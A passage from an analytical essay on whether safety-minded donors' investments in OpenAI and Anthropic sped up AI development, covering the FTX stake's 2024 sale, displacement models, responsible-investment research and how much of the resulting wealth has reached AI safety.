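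Anthropic was in a much better position than these charities. It had given FTX shares in exchange for the $500 million, so the administrators could recover the value by selling the shares. The result was almost the opposite of what a safety donor would want, because the frontier lab kept all the customers' money it had received, while some safety groups returned theirs and others never got what the fund had promised them.

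### The sales of 2024

By early 2024, dilution had reduced FTX's stake in Anthropic from 13.6% to 7.84%. That February, Judge John Dorsey of the Delaware bankruptcy court approved the administrators' request to sell it. A lawyer for some creditors objected that the sale might affect their rights, and the parties resolved the objection by adding a sentence or two to the order. FTX's lawyer, Andrew Dietderich, told the court that the administrators were selling the Anthropic shares "as we are selling everything", according to The Block's *Judge approves FTX plan to sell $1B stake in AI startup Anthropic*.

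The administrators had asked for freedom to sell in stages. Blockworks' *FTX can sell its Anthropic stake, judge rules* reported that they planned to choose the best moments after Anthropic raised new money. In the end they agreed both sales within about three months. The first, in a court filing of 22 March 2024, covered about two-thirds of the shares for $884 million, and the second, in a filing of 31 May, covered the rest for $452 million.

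The table lists the main buyers, based on three reports of the filings: The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million*, Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares*, and BeInCrypto's *Bankrupt FTX to Earn $800 Million from Anthropic Stake Sale*. The figures for the other buyers are the totals minus the named buyers' figures.

| Sale | Buyer | Shares | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
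| March 2024 | ATIC Third International Investment, Abu Dhabi | 16.6 million | $500 million |
| March 2024 | Jane Street | 3.3 million | $100 million |
| March 2024 | Funds managed by Fidelity | 1.5 million | $44 million |
| March 2024 | Others, including HOF Capital and the Ford Foundation | About 8.1 million | About $240 million |
| May 2024 | G Squared, a venture capital firm | 4.5 million | $135 million |
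| May 2024 | Others | About 10.5 million | About $317 million |

ATIC is an affiliate of Mubadala, an investment fund owned by the government of Abu Dhabi. It bought more than a third of the Anthropic shares FTX sold. Grigera Naón says Jane Street spent $1.34 billion, but that is the total all the buyers paid.

She also calls these "firesale" prices, which seems unfair to the administrators. Every buyer in the table paid about $30 a share, which valued Anthropic at about $17 billion. Press reports at the time put its value between $15 billion and $18 billion, so the administrators sold at the going rate. The company's value rose enormously afterwards.

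The sales show a weakness in Tallinn's argument that a safety donor's money keeps out investors who do not care about safety. It keeps them out only while the donor holds the shares. A donor may go bankrupt, die, divorce or need cash, and the stake can then pass to almost anyone who can pay for it. FTX's stake went largely to professional investors and a government fund, and none of the main buyers had a record of funding AI safety.

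Anthropic had some control over who bought the shares. CNBC reported in March 2024 that Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, had the right to challenge prospective investors, and that the company had ruled out selling to Saudi Arabia for national security reasons. A lab's founders may therefore be able to block a buyer they consider dangerous, but they would apply their own standards, and the original donor would have no say.

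The sale also did less harm than it might have. The buyers paid the bankruptcy estate, so Anthropic got no new money to spend on AI, and CNBC reported that the shares still carried no votes. However, Anthropic says that under the share structure it adopted for its 2026 listing, most non-voting shares become voting shares when an unaffiliated outsider buys them. It is unclear whether the buyers of FTX's shares ever gained votes in a similar way.

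### What the shares would be worth today

Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, 19 November 2026, and 7.84% of that is $137 billion. EconoTimes' *FTX Estate’s Anthropic Sale Returned $1.3 Billion; Stake Would Be $117.6 Billion* (2026) used the same method a month earlier with an expected valuation of $1.5 trillion. This method greatly overstates what FTX lost by selling because it ignores dilution after 2024.

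Counting shares is a better way to value FTX's stake. Basis Desk multiplies FTX's 44.54 million shares by the closing price of $97.17 and gets $43.28 billion, but the correct product is only $4.3 billion. The published total is right only if each of FTX's shares had been split into ten by the time of the listing.

The size of the company supports that reading. At $97.17 a share, a value of $1.75 trillion means that Anthropic had about 18 billion shares. With 445.4 million of them, FTX would have owned

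445.4 million ÷ 18 billion ≈ 2.5%.

FTX's stake would have fallen by about 68% since early 2024, from 7.84% to about 2.5%. A drop that large is plausible for a company that raised more than $100 billion in that time. Without the split, FTX would have been left with 0.25% of Anthropic, which would require dilution of about 97%.

The next table follows the same shares from purchase to listing. It counts each old share as ten throughout.

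| | Price per share | FTX's part of Anthropic | Value of all FTX's shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase, 2021 to 2022 | $1.12 | 13.6% | $500 million |
| Sales, 2024 | $3.00 | 7.84% when the court approved them | $1.34 billion |
| First day's close, November 2026 | $97.17 | 2.5%, if kept | $43.3 billion |

FTX's administrators gave up about $42 billion on paper. ATIC's shares alone would have been worth about $16 billion at the close if it had kept them all. Dilution would have cut FTX's original percentage by more than four-fifths, but the shares would still have been worth 87 times what FTX paid for them.

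The $42 billion figure is arithmetically correct but a poor measure of the administrators' judgement. They were managing money that belonged to people who had been waiting for it since 2022. Keeping the shares would have been another large bet with customers' money, on a private company whose shares were hard to sell. Nobody could have known in 2024 that Anthropic would be worth 100 times as much within three years. Giving customers the shares would have let each of them decide whether to take that risk, but FTX had a vast number of customers, and transfers of the shares were restricted.

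Bankman-Fried recently complained to the New York Times about the administrators' decision to sell, as Grigera Naón recounts. The shares would now be worth more than five times the $8 billion that was missing in 2022. But FTX's customers were still in real danger, because they had the right to withdraw their money on demand. When they tried to, the Anthropic stake had cost about 6% of what was missing, and FTX could not have turned it into cash within days. Even at 2024 prices, it would have covered only about a sixth of the gap.

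### A profit that paid for no safety work

The $1.34 billion went to FTX's creditors. It was about $836 million more than Alameda had paid, and the administrators said it was part of the reason they expected to repay customers in full. "In full" meant the dollar value of each account in November 2022, when cryptocurrency prices were very low, so customers who had held bitcoin missed its later rise. BeInCrypto reported that some customers argued the Anthropic money should go to them ahead of other creditors. None of the money went to safety grants, nor should it have, because it never belonged to Bankman-Fried.

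Anthropic's value was rising during Sam Bankman-Fried's trial, and his lawyers wanted to present the investment as evidence of good business judgement. Prosecutors asked the judge to exclude evidence about what the stake was worth. Their request makes sense, because the fraud lay in taking customers' money under false pretences, and later changes in the value of the shares did not alter that.

Judge Lewis Kaplan made a similar point at sentencing, when he compared Bankman-Fried to a thief who takes stolen money to Las Vegas, bets it successfully and then asks for a shorter sentence because he can repay his victims with the winnings.

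A simple example shows why the result can't justify the bet. Suppose someone takes $500 million of other people's money and buys a stake that has a 5% chance of growing to $43 billion and otherwise becomes worthless. The expected value is about $2.2 billion, more than four times the cost, so the purchase might appeal to a donor who cares only about the average result. But the owners of the money, who never agreed to the risk, lose all of it 95% of the time. These odds are invented, but the objection would remain if they were much better, because the customers had deposited their money for safekeeping.

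The investment worked as mission hedging in one limited sense, since Anthropic's value rose as AI advanced. At the close of the first day of trading, the shares were worth roughly eight times what Moskovitz and Tuna have given to all causes through Good Ventures. An honest donor who had bought the shares with their own money and kept them could have funded far more safety research than the Future Fund did.

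A hedge helps only if the donor still owns it when the money is needed. The Anthropic stake and the Future Fund's grants both depended on the same cryptocurrency business, so both were lost when it failed. An honest donor could reduce this risk by giving some of the shares to a charity while still solvent, because later creditors would find it much harder to seize them. That would not have saved FTX's stake, because the customers had a better claim to it than any charity did.

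## Did the donors' money speed up AI development?

FTX lost its Anthropic shares, but Anthropic had already received the $500 million and could spend it on building AI. Critics argue that all the safety donors' payments to frontier labs, including this one, helped the labs build powerful AI sooner, leaving less time to learn how to make it safe. Karnofsky partly agrees. He told Patel that, all else equal, faster progress is bad because it gives people less time to prepare, but that speed is not the only consideration.

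### A model of replacement

Tallinn's displacement argument turned on r, the fraction of a donor's payment that others would have supplied anyway. A payment of x adds (1 − r)x to a lab's funds, so if the lab spends b a year, the donor adds this many years of funding:

(1 − r)x / b

Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million. If others would have supplied 80% of that anyway and OpenAI spent $30 million a year, the grant added $6 million, or about ten weeks of spending.

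OpenAI's tax filings give real values for b. ProPublica's *Openai Inc* summarises the filings and lists the charity's spending as $11.2 million in 2016, $28.7 million in 2017 and $51.5 million in 2018. Spending fell to $3.3 million in 2019, when the staff moved to the for-profit arm, so later filings no longer show what the lab cost to run. The table applies the formula to 2017 and 2018.

| Share others would have supplied (r) | Funding added at 2017 spending | Funding added at 2018 spending |
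|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.6 months | 7.0 months |
| 50% | 6.3 months | 3.5 months |
| 80% | 2.5 months | 1.4 months |
| 95% | 0.6 months | 0.3 months |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

Even if nobody else would have provided the money, the grant paid for only about a year of OpenAI's work at the 2017 rate. An extra month of funding also does not necessarily speed up AI progress by a month, because a lab may be short of ideas or good researchers rather than cash, and its rivals do not automatically speed up when it does. But the formula can understate the effect. A lab that runs out of money at a bad moment may lose its researchers or close, and a small grant that prevents this matters far more than the table indicates.

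### The dispute over the OpenAI grant

The best-known defence of the grant on this point is a comment by Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for it, on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists. He put the probability that OpenAI would not have started up without Open Philanthropy at "effectively 0%". The account's other comments mention Cari and his software company, Asana.

The claim is true but does not settle much, because OpenAI had launched 15 months before the grant. Moskovitz went further. After rereading messages from 2016 and talking to Karnofsky, he thought that without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have raised more money and created its for-profit arm before 2019, or that its first donors might have given more. He hoped the grant had slowed AI development and was "quite skeptical" that it had sped it up.

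In the model, an r above 1 means that the grant slowed OpenAI down. If OpenAI, without the grant, had turned to investors early and raised $60 million from them, r would be 2, and the grant would have reduced OpenAI's funding by the equivalent of 12.6 months at the 2017 rate. This is possible, since investors later supplied far more than donors, but Moskovitz offered it as a hope and gave no evidence that any investor was ready to fund OpenAI in 2017.

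An anonymous commenter replied that critics of the grant need only believe that OpenAI would otherwise have had less money or accepted worse terms, not that it would have failed to start. The commenter asked why OpenAI would give up a board seat if it could have raised $30 million on better terms. Moskovitz answered that young organisations routinely give seats to their main backers, and that Altman had presented the seat as a friendly invitation that Open Philanthropy was free to decline. If so, the seat is weak evidence that OpenAI was desperate for the money.

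Another critic compared AI research to drawing balls from an urn. Each draw costs $1 million and has, say, a 1% chance of producing a breakthrough impressive enough to attract large investors. The chance of at least one breakthrough in n draws is

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

OpenAI raised about $133 million in gifts up to 2020, including the grant. That would pay for 133 draws, which brings the chance to 74%. Without the grant, OpenAI could have paid for 103 draws, and the chance would be 64%. If other donors would have replaced 80% of the grant, the gain shrinks from nine percentage points to less than two. The critic conceded that the gain would be small for a lab with access to much more money.

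The defender in this part of the exchange, probably Moskovitz again, had sat on the board of Vicarious, another AI research company. He wrote that investors there had responded to a good story and smaller milestones, so OpenAI would not have needed one spectacular result to survive. It only had to raise another $30 million at some price, he argued, and it could also have asked its founding donors for more of the $1 billion they had pledged.

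OpenAI's accounts suggest that last option would have been harder than it sounds. Civic Intelligence's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*, a detailed copy of the 2018 tax return, shows that OpenAI began that year with about $6.8 million in cash, less than two months of spending at the 2018 rate. It also owed $3.0 million to its own officers, directors or senior employees. Its income for 2018 included $20 million that a donor had pledged in 2017 but had not yet paid. Charities' public filings omit donors' names, but the sum equals the last two instalments of Open Philanthropy's grant. Without that $20 million, OpenAI would have received about $30 million in gifts while spending $51.5 million.

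Musk was unlikely to have replaced the grant, since his quarterly gifts ended in 2017. By early that year the founders had also realised that they would eventually need billions of dollars a year, and anyone who shared that view would have seen another $30 million gift as less decisive. But donors other than Musk and Open Philanthropy gave roughly $65 million between 2016 and 2020, so OpenAI had other people to ask. A value of r between 50% and 90% seems reasonable, which means the grant would have added between one and six months of funding at 2017 spending.

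Those months fell in the period when money was scarcest, before Microsoft's first investment in July 2019. That is the critics' best point, since a weaker OpenAI might have got Microsoft's $1 billion later or on worse terms. In its published case for the grant, Open Philanthropy did not estimate any such effect. It wrote that general support for OpenAI would probably be beneficial even without the partnership.

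### How replaceable were Anthropic's first investors?

Tallinn thinks that Anthropic's founders could have raised their Series A elsewhere. But Anjney Midha, another early investor, recalled in the 20VC podcast episode *Anj Midha on Investing $300M into Anthropic* (2026) that 21 of 22 venture capital firms turned the company down. According to *The Early Days of Anthropic*, Podcast Digest's summary of the interview, most of them asked what GPT-3 was. Several of Anthropic's founders had helped build that language model at OpenAI. The founders had hoped to raise $500 million but lowered their target to about $100 million.

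Both men have a motive for their version of the market, because plentiful money would mean that Tallinn's investment did little to speed up AI, while Midha looks unusually far-sighted if nearly everyone else refused. The accounts are partly compatible, since one willing firm with a large fund can lead a round that 21 others have rejected. Tallinn also describes the founders as wary of venture capital, but they were willing to meet 22 such firms. They would have had less reason to cut their target by four-fifths if money had been easy to raise. Midha's account is more specific, and it suggests that r was well below 1.

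Tallinn alone may also have been easier to replace than the safety donors as a group. If he had dropped out, Moskovitz or Schmidt might have bought his shares, so r for Tallinn could have been high. But to judge whether the group's money sped up AI, r should include only what investors outside the group would have supplied. By that standard, the Series A probably depended heavily on people who were worried about AI.

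FTX paid much more, only about five months later. Its $500 million happened to match the amount the founders had first hoped to raise. The next table compares the two payments using an invented figure for Anthropic's spending, $200 million a year.

| Share others would have supplied (r) | Whole Series A, $124 million | FTX's payment, $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6.0 months | 24 months |
| 50% | 3.7 months | 15 months |
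| 80% | 1.5 months | 6 months |

Some evidence suggests that Anthropic had alternatives to FTX. Amodei sold Bankman-Fried non-voting shares, which suggests that he did not feel forced to accept whatever terms Bankman-Fried wanted. However, Bankman-Fried may simply have been eager to invest, and the rest of the Series B came to only $80 million. The next investor known to have offered a comparable sum was Google, which had put in $300 million by April 2023, according to Semafor, a year and a half after Alameda paid.

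Even if a lab can replace a donor's money, waiting a year for the replacement leaves it a year behind. Without FTX's money, Anthropic would probably have survived on its Series A and a smaller second round, but with much less computing power in 2022. FTX's investment is therefore the most likely case of a safety donor greatly speeding up a frontier lab. The OpenAI grant was smaller and easier to replace, and Tallinn bought his DeepMind shares after the company already had a famous backer.

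### Where the displaced money goes

Suppose displaced investors put a fraction q of the money they would have invested into rival AI labs. The donor's payment then adds (1 − r)x to the first lab and qrx to its rivals, so total funding for AI labs rises by

x[1 − r(1 − q)].

Suppose 90% of a $50 million investment in a lab displaces money that other investors would have put in. Total AI funding rises by only $5 million if none of the displaced money goes to rival labs, and by $27.5 million if half does. If all of it does, the total rises by the full $50 million, however much money was displaced. Displacement therefore limits acceleration only when the investment displaces a large share of other investors' money and little of that money goes to rivals.

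Those two conditions rarely occur together. When few investors care about AI, as in Midha's account of 2021, a displaced investor would probably buy shares in some other kind of company, so q is low. But r is low too, because few others would have funded the lab. With r at 0.2 and q at 0.1, the donor's payment raises total AI funding by 82% of its value. In a boom, many investors want shares in any lab they can find, so r and q are both high. With r at 0.95 and q at 0.8, the increase is 81%. These values are invented, but they show that a change in the market that raises r can also raise q, leaving the donor's effect on AI funding almost the same.

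Investments made during a boom may have sped up AI development only slightly. Labs may then be short of chips and researchers rather than cash, so extra funding mostly raises prices and buys little extra progress. This argument is weaker for the early payments to OpenAI and Anthropic, because the labs' budgets were then small by later standards.

A donor could also accept that their investment increased total funding for AI labs, and argue that it matters who owns which lab. Keeping an investor who is indifferent to safety out of Anthropic might help the company stay cautious, even if that investor funds a rival instead. But the rival would then have more money, so the donor has to show that better ownership made Anthropic behave differently, and there is little public evidence that it did.

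### What the finance research implies

Economists have studied a similar problem in ethical investing. *A Theory of Socially Responsible Investment* (Oehmke and Opp, 2024) models when a socially responsible fund can change a company's choice between a dirty method of production and a clean one. The dirty method is more profitable but does more harm to the public. Investors who care only about profit have plenty of money and will fund either method.

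The answer depends on which harms a fund counts. A fund that counts only the harm done by companies it owns will buy companies that would have been clean anyway. It gives up no profit and changes nothing, because other investors still fund the dirty companies. To have an effect, a fund must count the harm that would occur if it did not invest, and be willing to lose money to prevent it.

Suppose a company can choose between a dirty method, which would earn it $15 million and do $20 million of harm to the public, and a clean method, which would earn it $10 million and do $2 million of harm. An owner interested only in profit chooses the dirty method. A fund can change that choice by making the clean method at least $5 million more attractive, for example by overpaying for shares that control how the company produces. The fund loses $5 million and prevents $18 million of harm. It would have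 prevented none by investing the same amount in a company that was already clean.

By Tallinn's own account, the Series A fails this test. He thinks Anthropic might have got a better valuation from other investors, which would mean the safety-minded investors paid less than the market price. In the model, a fund pays extra to make a company cleaner, whereas Anthropic's founders would have given up money to get owners they preferred. The later profits do not prove that the investors had no effect, since what matters is the price relative to the value expected at the time. But if Tallinn is right about the price, he was not paying reluctant founders to be more cautious.

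If Midha is right that profit-seeking money was scarce, the model applies differently. A responsible investor can then have an effect by letting a company grow beyond what others would fund. Oehmke and Opp find that this is the best way to help a clean company that cannot raise enough money, but they assume that the company's clean production is good for society. Critics dispute that assumption in Anthropic's case, since its growth also makes AI more powerful.

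The OpenAI grant involved the financial sacrifice that the model requires, because Open Philanthropy gave up all of the money. The grant fits less well with Oehmke and Opp's assumption that investors can observe which method the company uses and write the choice into a contract. Safe AI development is much harder to define than clean production, and Open Philanthropy relied on a director's influence rather than on such a contract.

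*The Allocation of Socially Responsible Capital* (Green and Roth, 2025) studies what happens when investors compete to own companies that do good. It identifies strategies that achieve more impact and higher returns than the usual ones. According to Oehmke and Opp, it also shows that funds that ignore their own impact compete for the same investments as funds that seek it, which reduces impact and profit. Something similar may have happened in Anthropic's Series A. If one safety donor mainly took another's place, the second donor could use the money elsewhere, but the investment didn't keep out an investor who was indifferent to safety.

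Green and Roth also find that a company can sometimes do more good by becoming more profitable than by directly increasing its social value. A likely reason is that ordinary investors will then fund its growth. This is encouraging for a company that makes medicines, but people disagree about whether a frontier lab's growth is good.

Impact investors in other industries face the same difficulty. The Stanford Social Innovation Review argues that an impact investment has to give a company cheaper capital than ordinary markets offer. Rittenberg, writing for the innovation-policy group SSTI, described a study that found most impact investors' deals would have gone ahead without them. He warned policymakers against relying on the study alone, because it had several weaknesses and no journal had yet published it. Still, it gives some reason to expect a high r when a company is already attractive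 to ordinary investors.

### Legitimacy and recruitment

Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that a donor can speed up a lab without adding any cash. He was writing a month after Open Philanthropy announced its grant of $30 million, which was only 3% of the $1 billion OpenAI expected to receive. If OpenAI did not need the money, he reasoned, it must have wanted something else, and the obvious candidate was the endorsement of a respected funder of AI safety. In an exchange below the essay, he added that if OpenAI did need the money, Open Philanthropy had helped expand an organisation that was increasing the risk.

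Readers objected that OpenAI already had famous founders and all the talent it wanted. One also noted that its $1 billion was pledged rather than in the bank. OpenAI had received only about 13% of it by 2020, so the grant could have provided useful cash as well as an endorsement. Hoffman expected the endorsement to matter most for newcomers, who would see OpenAI among Open Philanthropy's safety grantees and assume that experts approved of it.

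Open Philanthropy wanted some of this effect, since one of its aims was to make safety research more respectable. But an endorsement that helps a lab hire safety researchers can also help it hire people who make its models more capable, and researchers sometimes do both. According to Semafor, Amodei, who was advising Open Philanthropy, became a key figure at OpenAI in developing the large language models that led to ChatGPT.

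One commenter on the EA Forum guessed that people with effective altruist motives who worked at OpenAI had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years. The commenter thought Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant had a tiny effect by comparison, and noted that most of those people were not there because of the grant. Amodei, for example, was already at OpenAI when the grant was made. The effect of the cash is easier to calculate, but the effect on recruitment could be larger.

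*What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?* (Remmelt, 2023) lists other ways the safety movement helped the labs. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours recommended jobs at them, and AI Safety Camp trained researchers. The Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn co-founded, held a conference in 2015 that Musk attended before he helped to start OpenAI. Musk had other reasons to act, so the order of events does not show that the conference led to OpenAI's founding. Research on ethical investing has found little empirical support for indirect effects of this kind, so they deserve less confidence than a payment with a known date and amount.

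### Did Anthropic speed up the race?

When Tallinn called Anthropic's creation "proliferation", he was worried about the number of competitors as well as the amount of money. A new lab can make the others hurry even if it moves slowly, because they cannot be sure how long it will stay slow.

Events in 2022 give some support to this worry. According to later press accounts, rumours that Anthropic was building a chatbot spread inside OpenAI that autumn, and OpenAI's leaders then told staff to launch one within weeks. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November and set off a public race. Anthropic's defenders can point out that it was still holding back Claude at the time. But if the rumours influenced OpenAI's decision, Anthropic added to the pressure without releasing anything.

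It is harder to estimate how much later the race would have started without Anthropic. OpenAI was already building chatbots and had Microsoft's money, and Google had strong language models. If Anthropic had failed to find investors, its seven founders would probably have worked for another lab, perhaps speeding that one up. But Anthropic did add another company that needed products, customers and ever larger funding rounds. ChatGPT might have come a few months later without Anthropic, but a race of some kind was likely.

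The main reply is that a careful lab can improve safety enough to make up for the time lost to faster AI development. Anthropic's case for building frontier models is that some dangers appear only in the most capable ones. The best evidence that Anthropic influenced other labs is that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within eight months of its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. The idea did not come from Anthropic alone, and governments were asking all the labs for such commitments, but Anthropic published first.

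Tallinn accepted much of this in 2023 but still thought the gains were too small. Semafor reported that he thought Anthropic, OpenAI and the others were advancing so quickly that even conscientious companies could no longer keep AI under control. In 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to hold back even if its competitors did not. This supports his view because it shows that competition can weaken a norm at the lab that introduced it.

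A simple calculation shows how large the gains would have to be. Suppose safety researchers would have had T years before AI became dangerous, and the donors' money shortened this by d years. To complete the same total amount of research, they would have to work faster by a fraction

g = d / (T − d).

If T is ten years and d is six months, safety research has to go about 5% faster throughout the remaining nine and a half years. If d is two years, it has to go 25% faster. A lab that employs many of the field's researchers and gives them the best models to study could plausibly achieve a 5% speedup, but 25% would be much harder.

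In a forum debate about the OpenAI grant, one critic suggested that speeding up the AI race by even 0.001% could outweigh the grant's benefits. A defender replied that a speed-up that small would be well worth accepting to make OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment. He was right about that trade, since 0.001% of ten years is less than an hour, but he also thought the true speed-up was far greater.

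The calculation assumes that every year of research is equally useful, which doesn't consistently favour either side. Research on today's models may be much more useful than research on the weak models of 2017, as Anthropic's argument implies. If so, reaching powerful models sooner lets the most productive safety work start earlier. But the months lost just before AI becomes dangerous would also be the most valuable ones, and governments would lose that time too.

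## How much of the profit has gone to AI safety?

Very little of the donors' profit is known to have reached AI safety groups so far. Their stakes have produced enormous profits on paper, which could pay for research to make up for any time lost to faster AI development. But FTX's profit went to its creditors, and most of the other gains are still in shares.

Press reports often confuse four amounts: the paper value of a donor's shares, the amount pledged, the amount moved into a donor-advised fund, and the amount paid to charities. Suppose an Anthropic employee owns 100,000 shares, worth $8.3 million on paper at the listing price of $83. The employee pledges half, or $4.15 million, but can still withdraw the pledge. They then move 20,000 shares, worth $1.66 million, into a donor-advised fund. They can't take those shares back, but no working charity receives anything until the fund pays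 $200,000 to a research group. A headline could put the employee's giving at $4.15 million, although the research group has only $200,000 to spend.

The table gives each donor's figures under these four heads. Values "at listing" use the $83 price of November 2026.

| Donor | Paper value | Pledged | In a charitable vehicle | Grants paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | About $18 billion in Anthropic, December 2026 | No fixed sum since 2024 | Not public | $44 million in 2023 and $51 million in 2024, to all causes |
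| Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | Billions of dollars in Anthropic, November 2026 | Whole Anthropic stake, already transferred | Whole Anthropic stake, since 2025 | None known from the stake |
| Polaris Ventures | Undisclosed stake in Anthropic | No separate pledge known | Whole stake, because the owner is a foundation | None known from the stake |
| OpenAI Foundation | $130 billion in OpenAI, October 2025 | $25 billion, with no timetable | Whole stake | $7.5 million in 2024; $50 million in community grants announced by June 2026 |
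| Anthropic's founders | About $140 billion at listing | About $112 billion at listing | Not public | Not public |
| Anthropic's staff | Total not public | Total not public | Total not public | Total not public |

### Tallinn's giving came mostly from older wealth

In September 2026 the Estonian business newspaper Äripäev (2026) ranked Tallinn first on its national rich list, with more than €10 billion (about $11.5 billion), most of it in Anthropic. The newspaper's journalists thought his wealth could reach €25 billion to €30 billion in 2027 if Anthropic's market value approached $2 trillion.

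The later report of an $18 billion holding fits that estimate. Anthropic's shares were worth about $59 in its last private funding round and closed at $97 on their first day of trading. If nearly all of Tallinn's $11.5 billion was in Anthropic at the private price, those shares would have been worth about $19 billion at the first day's closing price.

Forbes.kz titled its November 2026 article on Jaan Tallinn "How Anthropic made one of its first investors a billionaire", so he made his earlier gifts from a much smaller fortune. By his own count, his donations paid for $44 million of grants in 2023 and $51 million in 2024. He counts only "endpoint grants", meaning money that has reached the organisations doing the work, not money still held by an intermediary. Most of the grant money went to reducing existential risks, from AI and from other sources.

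Tallinn gives much of this money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which runs grant rounds for him and a few other donors. Several advisers study the applications and estimate how valuable the first dollars to each group would be, and how quickly that value would fall as the group received more. Software then simulates the advisers taking turns to assign small sums to whichever group they rate highest at that point. The donors see the results and make the final decisions. Under this process, an unusual project that a committee might have rejected can get money if one adviser strongly favors it.

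The best evidence of where Tallinn's donations came from is a five-year pledge that ended in 2024. He promised to give each year at least the value of 20,000 ether, a cryptocurrency, at that year's lowest price. In 2024 that price was $2,100, so he owed $42 million, and he gave $51 million. A donor who expected to pay from Anthropic profits would probably not have chosen that formula. He also had money from Skype, and Anthropic's shares were hard to sell. He may have sold some privately, but no public record connects a particular grant to such a sale.

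The only cash profit Tallinn is known to have made from an AI lab before 2026 was about $6 million, from DeepMind. Even if he gave all of it to AI safety, it would equal about an eighth of the $51 million he gave in 2024. So when he says that investing in AI pays for safety work, he is mainly describing what he intends to do. His 2024 giving was 0.3% of what his Anthropic stake is now worth, but that comparison is unfair until he has had a reasonable chance to sell.

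### The Moskovitz and Tuna transfer

Moskovitz and Tuna have gone further than Tallinn in one respect, by giving up ownership of their Anthropic shares. Their spokesperson told The New York Times that they had moved the stake into an undisclosed non-profit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). The transfer is sometimes valued at about $500 million, but Pollard's account of the statement gives no value, so that figure is unconfirmed.

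The Times expected the investment to be worth billions, according to an extract posted by Matrice Jacobine (2026) in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, and this is at least plausible. Anthropic was worth $61.5 billion in March 2025, so $500 million of shares would then have been about 0.8% of the company. At the listing's $1.5 trillion valuation, 0.8% would be worth $12 billion, but later funding rounds would have diluted the stake. If the transfer took place later in 2025, at a higher valuation, the growth since then would be smaller.

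The same extract reports that Moskovitz had been a non-voting observer on Anthropic's board, and that he has publicly worried that the company is moving too fast for society to control. He told the Times that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety". But the transfer does not commit the money to AI safety. Coefficient Giving, their grantmaker, has directed more than $8 billion since 2014, some of it to global health and animal welfare. In July 2026 it raised its commitment to GiveWell, which evaluates global health charities, to $1 billion.

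The non-profit's legal form, which is not public, also affects what it may fund. An American private foundation can pay for technical research and policy analysis, but it can't fund election campaigns and faces tight limits on lobbying. A social welfare organisation, another kind of American non-profit, can lobby freely for AI laws and take some part in politics. If the couple chose a social welfare organisation, the Anthropic money could support work that Good Ventures has been unable to fund.

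Nearly all of the couple's safety grants to date must have come from other wealth, chiefly Moskovitz's Facebook shares.

Polaris Ventures, formerly the Center for Emerging Risk Research, has not disclosed the size of its Anthropic stake. Because it is a foundation, any profit from the stake would already be charitable money and would not depend on anyone keeping a promise. In 2021, it committed $15 million to the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on helping AI systems and people cooperate. That was too early for the money to have come from Anthropic's growth.

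### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI's nonprofit, which Musk and Open Philanthropy once funded, received 26% of the company in the October 2025 restructuring. That stake was worth about $130 billion, nearly a thousand times what all the nonprofit's donors had given by 2020. The nonprofit could in principle become the largest funder of AI safety.

The foundation has promised an initial $25 billion for curing diseases and for "AI resilience", its name for preparing society for the risks of advanced AI. It has not published how it will divide the money between them. AI resilience is also broader than AI safety, since it covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on children as well as model safety.

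The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) reported that OpenAI would not give a timetable for the $25 billion. Despite its name, the foundation is legally a public charity, so it is exempt from the rule that makes most large American foundations pay out 5% of their assets each year. A 5% payout on $130 billion would be $6.5 billion. The foundation gave $7.5 million in 2024, the year before the restructuring.

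Its grants have grown since then, but slowly. Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) lists $40.5 million in grants announced in December 2025 and $9.5 million in June 2026. Both sums came from a fund for community groups that supports work such as civic engagement and job training. By June the foundation was also finalising more than $130 million in grants for AI resilience, but had not paid them. It hoped to give $1 billion across all its programmes in 2026. At that rate it would take 25 years to spend the $25 billion.

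The delay has ordinary causes. In the middle of 2026 the foundation was still looking for an executive director, and most of its wealth was its stake in OpenAI, a private company. To raise cash, it has to sell shares or borrow against them. OpenAI filed confidentially in June to go public, and a listing would make selling easier. A coalition of more than 60 organisations wants the foundation to diversify before the listing, in case the value of AI companies collapses.

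### What Anthropic's founders and staff have promised

Anthropic's seven founders have made the largest pledge. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that they would donate "80% of our wealth", as Dina reported. Anthropic's filing for its listing describes the pledge more narrowly, as 80% of their personal equity in the company.

The pledge's value roughly tripled in eight months as the share price rose, without any founder promising a larger percentage of their holding. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*, published in March 2026, put it at $37.8 billion. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, calculated $79.4 billion from the price in the latest private round. At the listing price, the pledge was worth $112 billion.

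According to the filing, the pledges are voluntary and revocable, with no set dates or recipients. The founders have not promised the money to AI safety. Amodei announced the pledge in a passage about wealth concentration, so he may want to spend much of his share on reducing inequality. The first known plan for a gift also suggests an interest in inequality. In November, the US Treasury Secretary said that at least one founder would soon donate to Trump Accounts, a government savings programme for children.

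Each founder needs to keep only 2% of the ordinary shares they held at the listing to stay in the group that controls 50.1% of the general vote. A founder could therefore keep the promise to give away 80% without losing a say in the company.

Each of the seven founders sold about 3.38 million shares in the listing for about $280 million, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, or nearly $2 billion in total. It is not publicly known whether any of that money has gone to charity. This is the first time the founders have had enough cash to show whether they intend to give early, so their gifts in 2027 will be better evidence of that than their pledge.

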